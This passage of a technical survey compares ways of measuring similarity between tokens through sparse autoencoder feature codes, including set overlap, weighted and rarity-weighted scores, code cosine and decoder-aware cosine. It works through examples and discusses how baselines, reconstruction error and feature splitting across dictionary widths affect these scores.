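For tokens A and B, the dot product is 6 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 31 and the lengths are √42 and √31, so the code cosine is 0.86. Feature f1 supplies 30 of the 31. Without it, the code cosine would fall to 0.17, so a strong feature can dominate this score as a rogue dimension dominates a raw cosine. Weighted Jaccard is less sensitive to f1 because it adds values instead of multiplying them, but it would still fall to 0.14 without f1.

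Weighted Jaccard also depends on overall strength, which cosine ignores. Doubling every value in token B lowers weighted Jaccard from 0.46 to 0.33 but leaves the code cosine at 0.86. A researcher who thinks of B as the same content expressed more strongly would prefer the cosine. Code values are normally zero or above, so a code cosine runs from 0 to 1, and two tokens can't score as opposites as they can with raw vectors.

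Rarity is a separate consideration. If pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which feature i fires, a common choice of weight is

wᵢ = log₂(1 / pᵢ)

A feature that fires on half of all tokens has a weight of 1, and one that fires on one token in 1,024 has a weight of 10. Rarity-weighted Jaccard divides the total weight of the shared features by the total weight of all features active in either token. If f1 fires on half of all tokens and each of the other five features fires on one in 1,024, the score for A and B is 11 / 51 = 0.22. Multiplying each feature's value by its weight before taking the cosine has a much larger effect, lowering the code cosine from 0.86 to 0.21.

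Search engines have long weighted words in this way. *Latent Terms* (2026) extends the idea to retrieval models, which represent texts as vectors. It describes the vocabulary extracted from these models as ready for BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare terms more weight. BM25 also limits how much a very strong match can add to the score and adjusts for document length. Similar adjustments could make a feature such as f1 less dominant and reduce the effect of differences in how many features are active on each token.

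| Measure | Score for A and B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 2/6 = 0.33 | Shared features as a fraction of all features active in either token |
| Dice | 4/8 = 0.50 | Shared features as a fraction of the average set |
| Containment of A in B | 2/4 = 0.50 | How much of A's active set B also has |
| Overlap coefficient | 2/4 = 0.50 | How much of the smaller set lies inside the larger |
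| Weighted Jaccard | 6/13 = 0.46 | How much feature strength the tokens have in common |
| Code cosine | 31/36.1 = 0.86 | Whether the tokens have the same proportions of the same features, mostly the strong ones |
| Rarity-weighted Jaccard | 11/51 = 0.22 | Whether the tokens share features that few other tokens have |

So the same two tokens can score anywhere from 0.22 to 0.86. All of these measures treat different features as unrelated, even when their decoder directions are nearly the same.

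Tversky had some evidence that weights help. He asked 48 people to rate the similarity of 12 vehicles, in all 66 possible pairs, and 40 others to list each vehicle's features. The number of shared features had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity ratings. He then replaced the count with a sum over shared features:

f(A ∩ B) = Σ XₐX_b / N_X

where Xₐ and X_b are the proportions of people who listed feature X for each vehicle, and N_X is the number of vehicles that have it. A feature counts for more if many people listed it and for less if many vehicles share it. The correlation rose to 0.84. When he included the unshared features as well, weighting raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.87. The new formula changed the weights for strength and rarity together, however, so the study doesn't show how much each of them contributed.

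### Set sizes and thresholds

The choice of SAE affects which of these distinctions matter. TopK gives every token k active features. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, points out that TopK could in principle keep a feature with a negative score, though the trained SAEs in that study almost never did. If two tokens share s features, the number active in at least one of them is 2k − s, and so

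Jaccard = s / (2k − s)

Dice, containment and the overlap coefficient all equal s / k. They rank pairs in the same order as Jaccard and differ from it only in scale. With k = 20 and eight shared features, Jaccard is 8 / 32 = 0.25 and the others are 0.4. Two tokens must share two-thirds of their features to reach a Jaccard overlap of 0.5, so Jaccard scores look lower than many readers would expect.

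With ReLU or JumpReLU, the number of active features varies from token to token. If one token has 10 and another has 40, Jaccard can't exceed 10 / 40 = 0.25 and Dice can't exceed 20 / 50 = 0.4, even when the larger set contains all of the smaller one. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that fewer features activate on frequent sequences of tokens than on rare ones. A token from a frequent sequence and one from a rare sequence may therefore have a lower maximum score than two tokens from rare sequences, so studies of overlap need to control for frequency, as studies of cosine do.

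The overlap coefficient removes the limit but can give small sets misleadingly high scores. A token with two active features, both common, can score 1 with thousands of unrelated tokens. Containment has the same weakness when the smaller set is in the denominator, but it makes clear which token the researcher is asking about. Containment suits questions such as whether a long passage preserves everything the SAE detects in its summary.

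Researchers also have to decide when a feature counts as active. The active set includes every feature with a value above zero, but Li and colleagues count a feature as firing only if its value is above 1. For tokens A and B, thresholds of 0 and 1 both happen to give a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. A threshold of 2 leaves only f1 in each set and raises the overlap to 1. A threshold of 5 removes f1 from token B, where its value is exactly 5, but keeps it in token A, so the overlap falls to 0. Researchers who report a single Jaccard score should state the threshold and whether nearby thresholds give similar results.

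Weakly active features cause errors even at a fixed threshold. In the pentagon of five concepts, for example, neighbouring directions interfere with a strength of 0.31. If one token contains only the first concept and another contains only the second, a ReLU encoder activates the correct feature and its two neighbours for each token. The tokens share two of the four features active in either one, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.5 although they have no concept in common. Their weighted Jaccard overlap is 0.24, because each shared feature is weak in one of the tokens. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 0.5 removes the interference, and both scores become 0.

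In real models, raising the threshold removes some of the weak, less specific activations that Templeton and colleagues reported, but it also drops features for concepts that are only weakly present.

Weighting by strength makes a score more stable when weak features appear or disappear. If f2 drops out of token B, Jaccard falls from 0.33 to 0.17, weighted Jaccard from 0.46 to 0.38, and the code cosine from 0.86 to 0.85. The weighted scores still jump somewhat with JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, because a feature can go from a substantial value straight to zero.

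### Why unrelated tokens share features

A score of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated tokens score. The simplest baseline assumes that each token has k active features drawn at random from a dictionary of width m. Each of the first token's k features then has a probability of k / m of being active in the second, so the expected number of shared features is k² / m. Substituting this for s in the formula for Jaccard gives approximately

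(k² / m) / (2k − k² / m) = k / (2m − k)

With k = 20 and m = 16,384, this is 0.0006. The expected number of shared features is 400 / 16,384, or about 0.024. Only about one random pair in 41 would share any feature, so almost any overlap would be unusual by this standard.

Real text comes nowhere near this baseline. In Karne's study of Serbian in two scripts, for example, sentences with randomly chosen partners had an average overlap of 0.13, more than 200 times the chance level. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that all features fire equally often. For two tokens drawn independently from the same text, the expected number of shared features is really

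Σᵢ pᵢ²

because feature i fires on both with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. Squaring makes common features count for far more than rare ones. A feature that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.25 to the sum, whereas one that fires on one token in 1,000 adds only 0.000001. The sum is smallest when all the rates are equal, so for a given average number of active features per token, random sets give the lowest possible value.

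A few very common features can explain a high baseline. Suppose four of the 20 active features fire on every token and the other 16 are random picks from the rest of the dictionary. Unrelated tokens then share slightly more than four features on average, and their Jaccard overlap is about 0.11. If instead eight features each fire on half of all tokens, unrelated tokens share about two, and the overlap is 0.05. So an average of 0.13 doesn't mean that random partners had something specific in common.

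SAEs contain many features that fire frequently, called dense features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated whether dense features are training errors. They removed the directions of these features from the activation vectors and trained new SAEs. This suppressed new dense features, which suggests that dense features reflect something in the vectors themselves. Some tracked a token's position, some its part of speech, and others the current context or the letters the model was about to produce. Another group mainly reconstructed the leading principal components.

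This last group can give feature overlap some of the same faults as raw cosine. The leading components can make unrelated vectors look similar, and if an SAE assigns features to those components, unrelated tokens can share some active features for the same reason. An SAE therefore doesn't automatically remove the common background from a comparison, even though its features are sparse on average.

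Dense features also tend to come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. Suppose one feature in a pair fires when a token's vector falls on one side of a midpoint along a line, the other fires when it falls on the other side, and each fires on half of all tokens. Two unrelated tokens then share one of the pair half the time, so four such pairs would give them two shared features on average. The count can also understate similarity near the midpoint, because two tokens with almost identical positions on either side of it share neither feature.

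The most direct remedy is to measure the average score of randomly paired real tokens, then use it as the baseline and rescale as for raw cosines. If random pairs average 0.13 and the pair of interest scores 0.25, the adjusted score is (0.25 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.14. This accounts for dense features even if no one has identified them, but again it doesn't change the ranking of pairs.

Randomly paired tokens are often too easy a baseline. If both tokens in a pair are full stops at the end of a sentence, they will probably share features for punctuation and position, so the baseline should consist of other pairs of final full stops. Two occurrences of the same word may also share many features whatever their contexts, since 76% of features in *Tokenized SAEs* responded to some single token. To test whether an SAE distinguishes the senses of "bank", a researcher should compare a pair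 of financial uses with a pair containing one financial use and one river use. Two financial uses will share more features than a random pair of words even if the SAE does not distinguish the senses.

Another remedy is to remove features that fire on more than a certain fraction of tokens, such as 10%. Tversky's experiments support this idea for human judgement. He argued that a feature shared by every object in a set can't help to classify them. Being real, for example, doesn't help to classify a set of actual animals, but it does if the set also includes centaurs and mermaids. He asked people to rate how similar pairs of neighbouring countries were. They rated the same pairs as more similar on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent, because sharing a continent had become informative.

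A feature's firing rate depends on the text used to measure it. A feature for computer code might fire on 1% of tokens in a general collection and on nearly all tokens in a collection of programs. With rarity weights from the general collection, sharing this feature would count as strong evidence that two lines of code are similar. That wouldn't help a researcher find which lines are most alike, because nearly all of them share it.

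Removing common features loses useful information if they are as meaningful as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues claim. Two nouns may be similar inside a model partly because they are both nouns, and deleting a dense part-of-speech feature would hide that similarity. The cut-off is also arbitrary, so two features that are almost equally common can be treated differently, with one ignored and the other counted in full. After the removal, TopK tokens no longer all have the same number of active features, so the choice between Jaccard and the other measures matters again.

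Rarity weights avoid the sudden cut-off, but they depend on accurate firing rates. A feature that fired three times in a sample of a million tokens has a weight of about 18, but it could easily fire once or six times in another sample. It counts 18 times as much as a feature that fires on half of all tokens, so an unreliable rare feature can change the ranking. Reporting the plain and weighted scores together, each with its matched baseline, can reveal the problem.

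### Overlap as a sign of redundancy

High overlap between tokens can also be a complaint about the dictionary. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, studied SAEs that divide their dictionary among many smaller networks, or experts. For each token, a router chooses one or more experts, and TopK then selects the active features from those experts only. To measure how diverse the active features were, Xu and colleagues averaged the overlap over every pair of N tokens:

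average overlap = [1 / N(N − 1)] Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / k

The sum includes every ordered pair of different tokens i and j. With TopK, each term is the Dice coefficient of one pair. The average was calculated for 13,500 verb tokens from their activations in layer 8 of GPT-2.

Xu and colleagues take high overlap to mean that the dictionary is redundant, with different tokens activating much the same features and many features covering overlapping concepts, and low overlap to mean that features are more specific. Their method for reducing redundancy exaggerates the differences between the features within each expert, and lowered the average overlap by 6.19% when several experts were active. But all the tokens in the test were verbs, so some overlap would be correct. A single accurate feature for verbs would fire on every token and add 1 / k to every pair's score.

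Duplicate features can raise or lower the score. Xu and colleagues found that two of the eight strongest features for the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit were both labeled "Apple/ios". If another token also activated both, the pair would share two features for one concept. If one token activated only the first copy and another only the second, they would share no feature for that concept.

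Xu and colleagues describe this second effect in SAEs that use one expert per token. Similar tokens were activating different copies of the same features, so they consider it misleading to read diversity into the fact that most token pairs shared no features. The design also keeps overlap low, because tokens assigned to different experts can't share any feature. If the router chose uniformly at random among 64 experts, only one pair in 64 would have the same expert. Redundancy can therefore occur with either high or low overlap scores, and Xu and colleagues measured the similarity between the features themselves to tell when it was present.

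The average has a further limitation. If feature f fires on n_f of the N tokens, it adds 1 to the number of shared features in n_f(n_f − 1) ordered pairs. Adding these up gives

average overlap = Σ_f n_f(n_f − 1) / [k N(N − 1)]

The formula depends only on how many times each feature fires, not on which tokens it fires on. Suppose that in some dictionary, verbs of motion share one group of features and verbs of speech share another. Randomly reassigning those features among the verbs, while keeping each feature's firing rate and the number of features active on each verb the same, would destroy this pattern without changing the average.

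Xu and colleagues also report the distribution of overlaps, which can reveal such a pattern. Most pairs shared no features, while a smaller group shared several. This group became more prominent when several experts were active, particularly with more than 16 active features per token. Here they interpret greater overlap as a good sign, because they think it comes from similar tokens sharing features. Plotting the overlaps of similar and dissimilar verbs separately would test this explanation.

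## When do feature overlap and raw cosine agree, and why do they part?

An SAE reconstructs an activation vector as a weighted sum of decoder directions, so the dot product of two activation vectors is a sum of terms for pairs of features, plus terms for whatever the SAE leaves out. Feature overlap can disagree with raw cosine because it uses only some of these terms.

### Splitting the dot product

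Let x and y be the activation vectors of two tokens. Each is the sum of the decoder bias c, the feature contributions and a reconstruction error:

x = c + r + e, where r = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

y = c + r′ + e′, where r′ = Σⱼ z′ⱼdⱼ

Subtracting c from both vectors and multiplying gives

(x − c) · (y − c) = r · r′ + (r · e′ + e · r′ + e · e′)

Decoder directions have length one, so dᵢ · dᵢ = 1 and the first part splits again:

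r · r′ = Σᵢ zᵢz′ᵢ + Σ_{i≠j} zᵢz′ⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)

The first sum contains the shared-feature terms, which are positive only for features active in both tokens. The second contains the cross terms, each of which pairs a feature of one token with a different feature of the other and is nonzero only if the two features' directions are not perpendicular. The bracketed terms in the earlier equation are the error terms.

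In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) write the feature part more compactly as zᵀGz′. Here G is the Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between all pairs of directions and has ones on its diagonal.

This expansion holds for any SAE, even a poor one. If no features are active, everything is in the error terms. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE architecture builds in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, so changing the architecture can reveal some concepts and hide others. Two SAEs can therefore divide nearly the same dot product into quite different lists of shared features.

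### When the scores are equal

Suppose that the decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are all perpendicular to each other, and that the reconstruction error is zero. The cross terms and error terms vanish. Applying the same expansion to x with itself gives ‖x − c‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ², so the vector is exactly as long as its code. Dividing by the lengths gives

(x − c) · (y − c) / (‖x − c‖ ‖y − c‖) = Σᵢ zᵢz′ᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

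The left side is the raw cosine after centring on c, and the right side is the code cosine. If all active features also have the same value, the code cosine becomes |A ∩ B| / √(|A||B|). When the active sets A and B are the same size, this equals the Dice coefficient, which ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard.

Centring on c differs slightly from subtracting the layer's mean vector, because feature values are normally zero or above and so have positive averages. If the errors average zero, the layer's mean is c plus the sum of each feature's average value times its direction. To make the code cosine match a mean-centred raw cosine, a researcher should first subtract each feature's average value from the code. Otherwise, features that fire on most tokens leave part of the common offset in the comparison.

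In practice, the directions can't all be perpendicular. A space with n coordinates has room for at most n perpendicular directions, and the smallest Gemma 2 model has 2,304 coordinates for an SAE with 16,384 features. There is a minimum amount of interference for m features. The eigenvalues of G add up to m, and at most n of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m² / n. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the same total. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining m(m − 1) entries gives

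average of (dᵢ · dⱼ)² ≥ (m − n) / [n(m − 1)]

For these sizes, the typical dot product is at least 0.019 in absolute value, barely less than the 0.021 expected for random directions. Dot products this small have little effect on a comparison of tokens. If their signs are random, the cross terms mostly cancel and change the cosine by only about 0.02, however many features are active.

Dot products that are mostly positive matter far more. Suppose two tokens each have 20 active features with value 1, share none of them, and every pair of the 40 directions has a dot product of 0.05. The 400 cross terms between the tokens add up to 20. Each reconstruction, without c, has a squared length of 20 + 380 × 0.05 = 39, so the cosine is 20 / 39 = 0.51. A small component shared by all the directions has the same effect as the common offset in raw activation vectors, and subtracting c doesn't remove it.

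SAE training affects the size of the cross terms. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest when the SAE had the correct L0. With too many or too few active features, the decoder directions mixed several underlying directions and overlapped more. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) finds that decoder directions in released SAEs from five model families are not near the geometric floor for dictionaries of their shape. Its measurements include features that never fire, and these features can't affect the similarity of any two tokens.

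### Where the scores disagree

The simplest disagreement involves two tokens that each have one active feature. The features differ, but their directions have a cosine of 0.9. The active sets don't overlap, so Jaccard overlap and code cosine are both 0. Without c, each reconstruction is a multiple of its feature's direction, so the cosine between the reconstructions is 0.9.

Two tokens can have high raw cosine similarity but share few features when a concept comes in degrees. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), SAEs reconstruct a curved set of activation vectors in roughly straight pieces, with individual features covering local regions. Tokens for two nearby years could then be close together on the curve but activate different features.

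A cosine as high as 0.9 between active features may be unusual in language models. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for near-duplicate directions in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 and found that some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE the researchers examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Near-duplicates were more common in SAEs for Inception-v1, a vision model. But many slight overlaps can matter as much as one close pair, as the example with dot products of 0.05 shows.

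The SAE's encoder also affects whether feature overlap and raw cosine agree. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) studies SAEs that use matching pursuit, which selects one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next. It finds that standard SAEs tend to learn nearly perpendicular directions, while matching-pursuit SAEs can learn closely aligned ones as long as they don't fire on the same input. When closely aligned features fire on different tokens, feature overlap misses the similarity between those tokens.

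Feature overlap and cosine can also disagree because overlap ignores how strongly each feature is active. Take two tokens with codes (10, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 10) over the same three features. The active sets are identical, so their Jaccard overlap is 1. The cosine is much lower because each token's strongest feature is weak in the other. The dot product of the codes is 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 and each code has squared length 102, so the code cosine is 21 / 102 = 0.21. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the cosine of the reconstructions is also 0.21.

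Now suppose the first and third directions have a cosine of 0.9. The cross terms add 0.9 × (10 × 10 + 1 × 1) = 90.9 to the dot product, and each squared length rises to 120. The cosine of the reconstructions becomes 111.9 / 120 = 0.93. The code cosine is still 0.21 because it uses the features' strengths but not their directions.

Cross terms can also be negative, for example when two dense features have opposite directions. If one token activates only the first feature and another activates only the second, their reconstructions have a cosine of −1, but their code cosine is 0, the same as for two unrelated tokens.

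| Two tokens | Jaccard | Code cosine | Cosine of reconstructions, without c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature each, directions with cosine 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One feature each, opposite directions | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20 features each, none shared, all dot products 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| (10, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 10), perpendicular directions | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The same codes, first and third directions with cosine 0.9 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.93 |

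### A similarity that uses the decoder

A compromise is to keep the codes but include the dot products between directions:

decoder-aware similarity = zᵀGz′ / √(zᵀGz · z′ᵀGz′)

The numerator is r · r′ and the denominator is ‖r‖ ‖r′‖, so this is the cosine of the two reconstructions after subtracting c. Replacing G with the identity matrix gives the code cosine, which treats all directions as perpendicular. Anyone who needs only the number can decode both tokens and take the ordinary cosine. But writing it with G makes the score a sum over pairs of features, so a researcher can see how much each pair contributes.

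In the earlier example, the codes of two tokens had a cosine of 0.86. Token A has f1 = 6, f2 = 1, f3 = 1 and f4 = 2, and token B has f1 = 5, f2 = 1, f5 = 2 and f6 = 1. If the directions of f4 and f5 have a cosine of 0.9 and all other pairs of directions are perpendicular, the lengths stay at √42 and √31, because neither token has both f4 and f5.

| Feature in A | Feature in B | Contribution to the score |
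|---|---|---|
| f1 | f1 | 6 × 5 / 36.1 = 0.83 |
| f2 | f2 | 1 × 1 / 36.1 = 0.03 |
| f4 | f5 | 2 × 2 × 0.9 / 36.1 = 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.96 |

The extra row is easy to understand if f4 is labeled "loans" and f5 is labeled "mortgages", but most rows are harder to read. Two tokens with 20 active features each have 400 feature pairs. If the tokens share eight features, eight pairs give shared-feature terms and the other 392 give cross terms, many of them tiny and between features with unrelated labels. Listing only the largest terms makes the explanation readable, but the omitted terms may add up to more than the listed ones, as they would in the example with dot products of 0.05. The list should therefore include the total of the omitted terms.

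Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, use the same formula to search compressed embeddings, the vectors that a recommender system stores for its items. They call it "slower but more precise" than comparing codes directly. It is slower because it needs k² feature pairs instead of k. In their offline tests, it gave the best balance of accuracy and storage. That suggests cross terms carry useful information, though the test used item embeddings from a media company's private catalogue, and the SAE was trained to preserve cosine similarity. In a live test, they compared codes directly, with 32 active features out of 4,096, and click-through was only 1.35% lower than with the uncompressed embeddings.

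Whether to include cross terms depends on why the directions overlap. Liu and colleagues treat the overlap as a consequence of superposition among uncorrelated features. A dot product between two activation vectors then reflects both what the model represents and how it arranges its features. On this view, the cross terms are interference, so it is better to compare the recovered features. The theory is about comparing models, which can arrange features differently, but the same objection to raw dot products applies to comparing two tokens in one model.

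On the opposite view, directions overlap because their features are related. "Loans" and "mortgages" may be close together because the model uses them in similar ways, and ignoring their overlap would discard real similarity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real features occur together, though their analysis leaves this out. Both explanations can be true in one dictionary. Random overlaps of about 0.02 look like interference, while a cosine of 0.9 between related features is very unlikely to be accidental in 2,304 dimensions.

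The rest of the language model receives the activation vector rather than the SAE's code. Suppose two features have unit-length decoder directions with a cosine of 0.9. A later component that measures activations along the first direction gets 1 from the first feature and 0.9 from the second, so it hardly distinguishes them. But a component that measures along the difference between the directions, which has a length of 0.45, could still tell them apart. Decoder-aware similarity treats the two features as nearly the same, which is right for the first component but may be misleading for the second.

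It also keeps the assumption that the ordinary dot product is the right measure of similarity. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) points out that the similarity of two decoder directions has meaning only relative to a chosen measure of distance. The paper argues that the natural distance between activation vectors depends on how much the model's predictions differ, and that training an SAE on squared error imposes Euclidean distance instead.

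### The similarity in the error

Decoder-aware similarity still leaves out the error terms. To see how much they can matter, suppose each token's error is perpendicular to both reconstructions and makes up a fraction u of the squared length of the centred vector. Then

cos(x − c, y − c) = (1 − u) cos(r, r′) + u cos(e, e′)

Templeton and colleagues' SAEs account for at least 65% of the variance, so the unexplained share, u, is at most 0.35. At u = 0.35, two tokens whose reconstructions have a cosine of 0.8 have a raw cosine of 0.52 if their errors are unrelated, 0.87 if the errors point the same way, and 0.17 if they point in opposite directions. Two tokens with perpendicular reconstructions can still have a raw cosine of 0.32 if their errors have a cosine of 0.9, and a list of shared features would not explain that similarity.

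Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAE errors have much more structure than random noise. If the errors were random noise, e · e′ would usually be close to zero, and the error would mostly lower raw cosines. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that SAEs don't explain. Using about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map from each vector to its SAE error and tested it on held-out vectors. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Their predictions of the error's squared length were more accurate, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance across the SAEs they compared by width and L0.

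This matters for similarity because a linear map sends similar vectors to similar outputs. If the predictable part of the error is Bx for some matrix B, then that part is similar for any two tokens with similar components in the directions that B preserves. Engels and colleagues interpret their result as a sign of large subspaces that the SAE mostly fails to learn. Tokens that are alike in such a subspace would share that likeness in their raw vectors but not in their features. The study didn't measure similarity between tokens, however, so it doesn't show how often this happens or how much it contributes to a typical cosine.

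Google's Gemma 2 SAEs also produced reconstructions about 10% shorter than the original vectors. Uniform shortening would leave every cosine unchanged, but the linearly predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation vector, so the SAEs changed the vectors' direction too.

A larger dictionary may recover some of the missing similarity. Engels and colleagues split the error of one SAE for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into a linearly predictable part and the rest, then trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the predictable part left about 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other. Its features also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. So the predictable part probably contains more features that a larger dictionary could learn. In the middle layers, however, the unpredictable part stayed roughly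 constant as dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0. A more powerful encoder hardly reduced it either.

The missing part affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size. Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. An overlap score should therefore come with the share of each token's squared activation length that is in the error, because an SAE with a low average error may still reconstruct the two tokens being compared poorly.

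### How much of the geometry survives

A low average reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that feature overlap and raw cosine will agree. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) notes that a code can contain enough information to reconstruct an input precisely and still fail to place similar inputs near each other. When the reconstruction is imperfect, even decoder-aware similarity depends on where the error falls.

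Two tokens with centred activations (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have a raw cosine of 0.6. One SAE could represent both with a single shared feature and reconstruct each as (1, 0). Another could use a different feature for each token and reconstruct them as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Both SAEs have one active feature and a squared error of 0.25 per token. But the cosine between the reconstructions and the Jaccard overlap between the active features are both 1 for the first SAE and both 0 for the second.

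Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether real SAEs have this kind of freedom. He used linear readouts, which predict a property of a token from a weighted sum of its coordinates and are fitted with a penalty on large weights. He proved that readouts fitted separately to the original vectors and to the reconstructions make identical predictions for every possible property exactly when all the dot products between tokens match. He then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra penalty for differences between the two sets of predictions. Across three pairs of runs, this extra penalty reduced the differences by 10.6% to 11.4% compared with ordinary training, with almost the same reconstruction error and similar sparsity.

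Ordinary training therefore loses some structure among tokens that an SAE with the same budget could keep. The extra penalty preserves more of that structure, but in a matched pair of SAEs trained on Pythia, another language model, it didn't help classifiers that could use only a few features. Preserving the dot products in the reconstructions therefore doesn't guarantee that a short list of features will be more informative.

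Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *No More K-means*, prove a limit on the gap between the raw and code dot products. If centred vectors have length at most B and reconstruction errors have length at most ε, then

|(x − c) · (y − c) − z · z′| ≤ 2Bε + ε² + δ‖z‖ ‖z′‖

Here δ measures how far the directions active in either token are from orthonormal. The first two terms bound the effect of the error, and the last bounds the effect of the cross terms. In the example with two features at a cosine of 0.9, δ is 0.9 and the bound is exact.

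The guarantee is much weaker for the error. For vectors of length one, keeping 2ε + ε² below 0.1 requires ε below 0.049, so the SAE may leave out no more than 0.24% of the squared length. If it leaves out 35%, the limit is 1.53, which is almost useless for a dot product that can only range from −1 to 1. Actual gaps may be much smaller, since the proof allows for the worst case. Guo and colleagues also built a successful document search system on sparse token codes, but they trained those codes partly to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones, so its success doesn't show that an SAE trained only to reconstruct vectors preserves their dot products.

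Direct measurements of pairwise similarity are more relevant here. *ISBC* (2026) converts text embeddings into binary codes and correlates the cosine distances between texts before and after the conversion. With 16 features and a target of six active per text, the correlation was 0.494, so a linear fit would explain about 24% of the variance. These codes are far coarser than a typical SAE's and don't record how strongly each feature is active. Wider codes distinguished more texts, but a text and its nearest neighbour shared the same code less often.

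The same test on SAE codes for individual tokens would be more informative if it included decoder-aware similarity. A researcher could correlate both the code cosine and the decoder-aware score with the centred raw cosine over the same pairs. If only the code cosine correlated poorly, the main problem would be the missing cross terms. If both did, reconstruction error would be the more likely cause.

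Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, compare SAE codes with raw activation vectors for groups of tokens. They used GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 models and text about months, weekdays and chemical elements. They reduced both kinds of vector to 50 dimensions, clustered each kind separately and compared the two arrangements of cluster centres. Their measure, Procrustes disparity, is zero when two arrangements match after shifting, rotating and rescaling. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 for weekdays, 0.40 to 0.61 for months and 0.53 to 0.63 for chemical elements.

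The arrangement of weekdays therefore changed less than the other two. But the researchers reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which mainly preserves neighbourhoods and can distort larger distances. They applied it separately to the raw vectors and the codes, and usually found different numbers of clusters in the two. Some of the disparity may come from these steps rather than from the SAE, and an arrangement of cluster centres can't show whether the SAE preserved the similarity of any particular pair of tokens.

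## How much does the overlap depend on feature splitting and the dictionary chosen?

Different SAEs can give different overlap scores for the same two tokens, even when the activation vectors are identical. A wider dictionary often has several specific features where a narrower one has a single broad feature. Even dictionaries of the same width differ, because training starts from random weights.

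### How features split

Bricken and colleagues named the first effect feature splitting. They trained SAEs of several widths on one layer of a small transformer. The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That feature seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 features had three base64 features. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. The SAE with 16,384 features had many more.

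Features for single words split by context as the dictionary gets wider. In the narrowest dictionary, one feature fired most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose and made general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The widest dictionary had separate features for "the" in writing about machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and in abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". An occurrence of "the" in machine learning and one in abstract algebra would therefore share a feature in the narrowest dictionary that they might not share in the widest.

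Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would find an ideal set of features, many of them very similar to one another, and that a narrower SAE would roughly summarize that set with fewer, broader features. If so, the choice of width would matter less than it seems. But the features in their dictionaries didn't form a neat tree. Some broad features split, while others merged to form the more specific ones.

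### New features and combined features

Later work found that larger dictionaries do more than split the features of smaller ones. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask took two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features. They added the wider SAE's features to the narrower one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. Adding a feature should reduce the error if it carries new information, but increase it if the narrower SAE already captures that information, because the reconstruction then includes the same content twice.

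They divided the wide SAE's 1,536 features by how closely each decoder direction matched its nearest neighbour in the narrow SAE. For 657 features (43%), the cosine was 0.7 or less, and 628 of these reduced the error when added. Of the 879 closer matches, 598 increased the error. One of the new features fired on "make sure", while its nearest neighbour, with a cosine of only 0.35, fired on words such as "suggest" and "note". So a wider dictionary can also raise an overlap score, because two tokens from the phrase "make sure" may share a feature that the narrow SAE doesn't have.

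*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) extended the method to wider SAEs and to Gemma 2, and found a third kind of change. Some features in the wider SAEs each closely matched several features in the narrower one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. The paper illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, and needs only one. Sparsity training rewards the larger SAE for using fewer features, although it has learned nothing new about colours or shapes.

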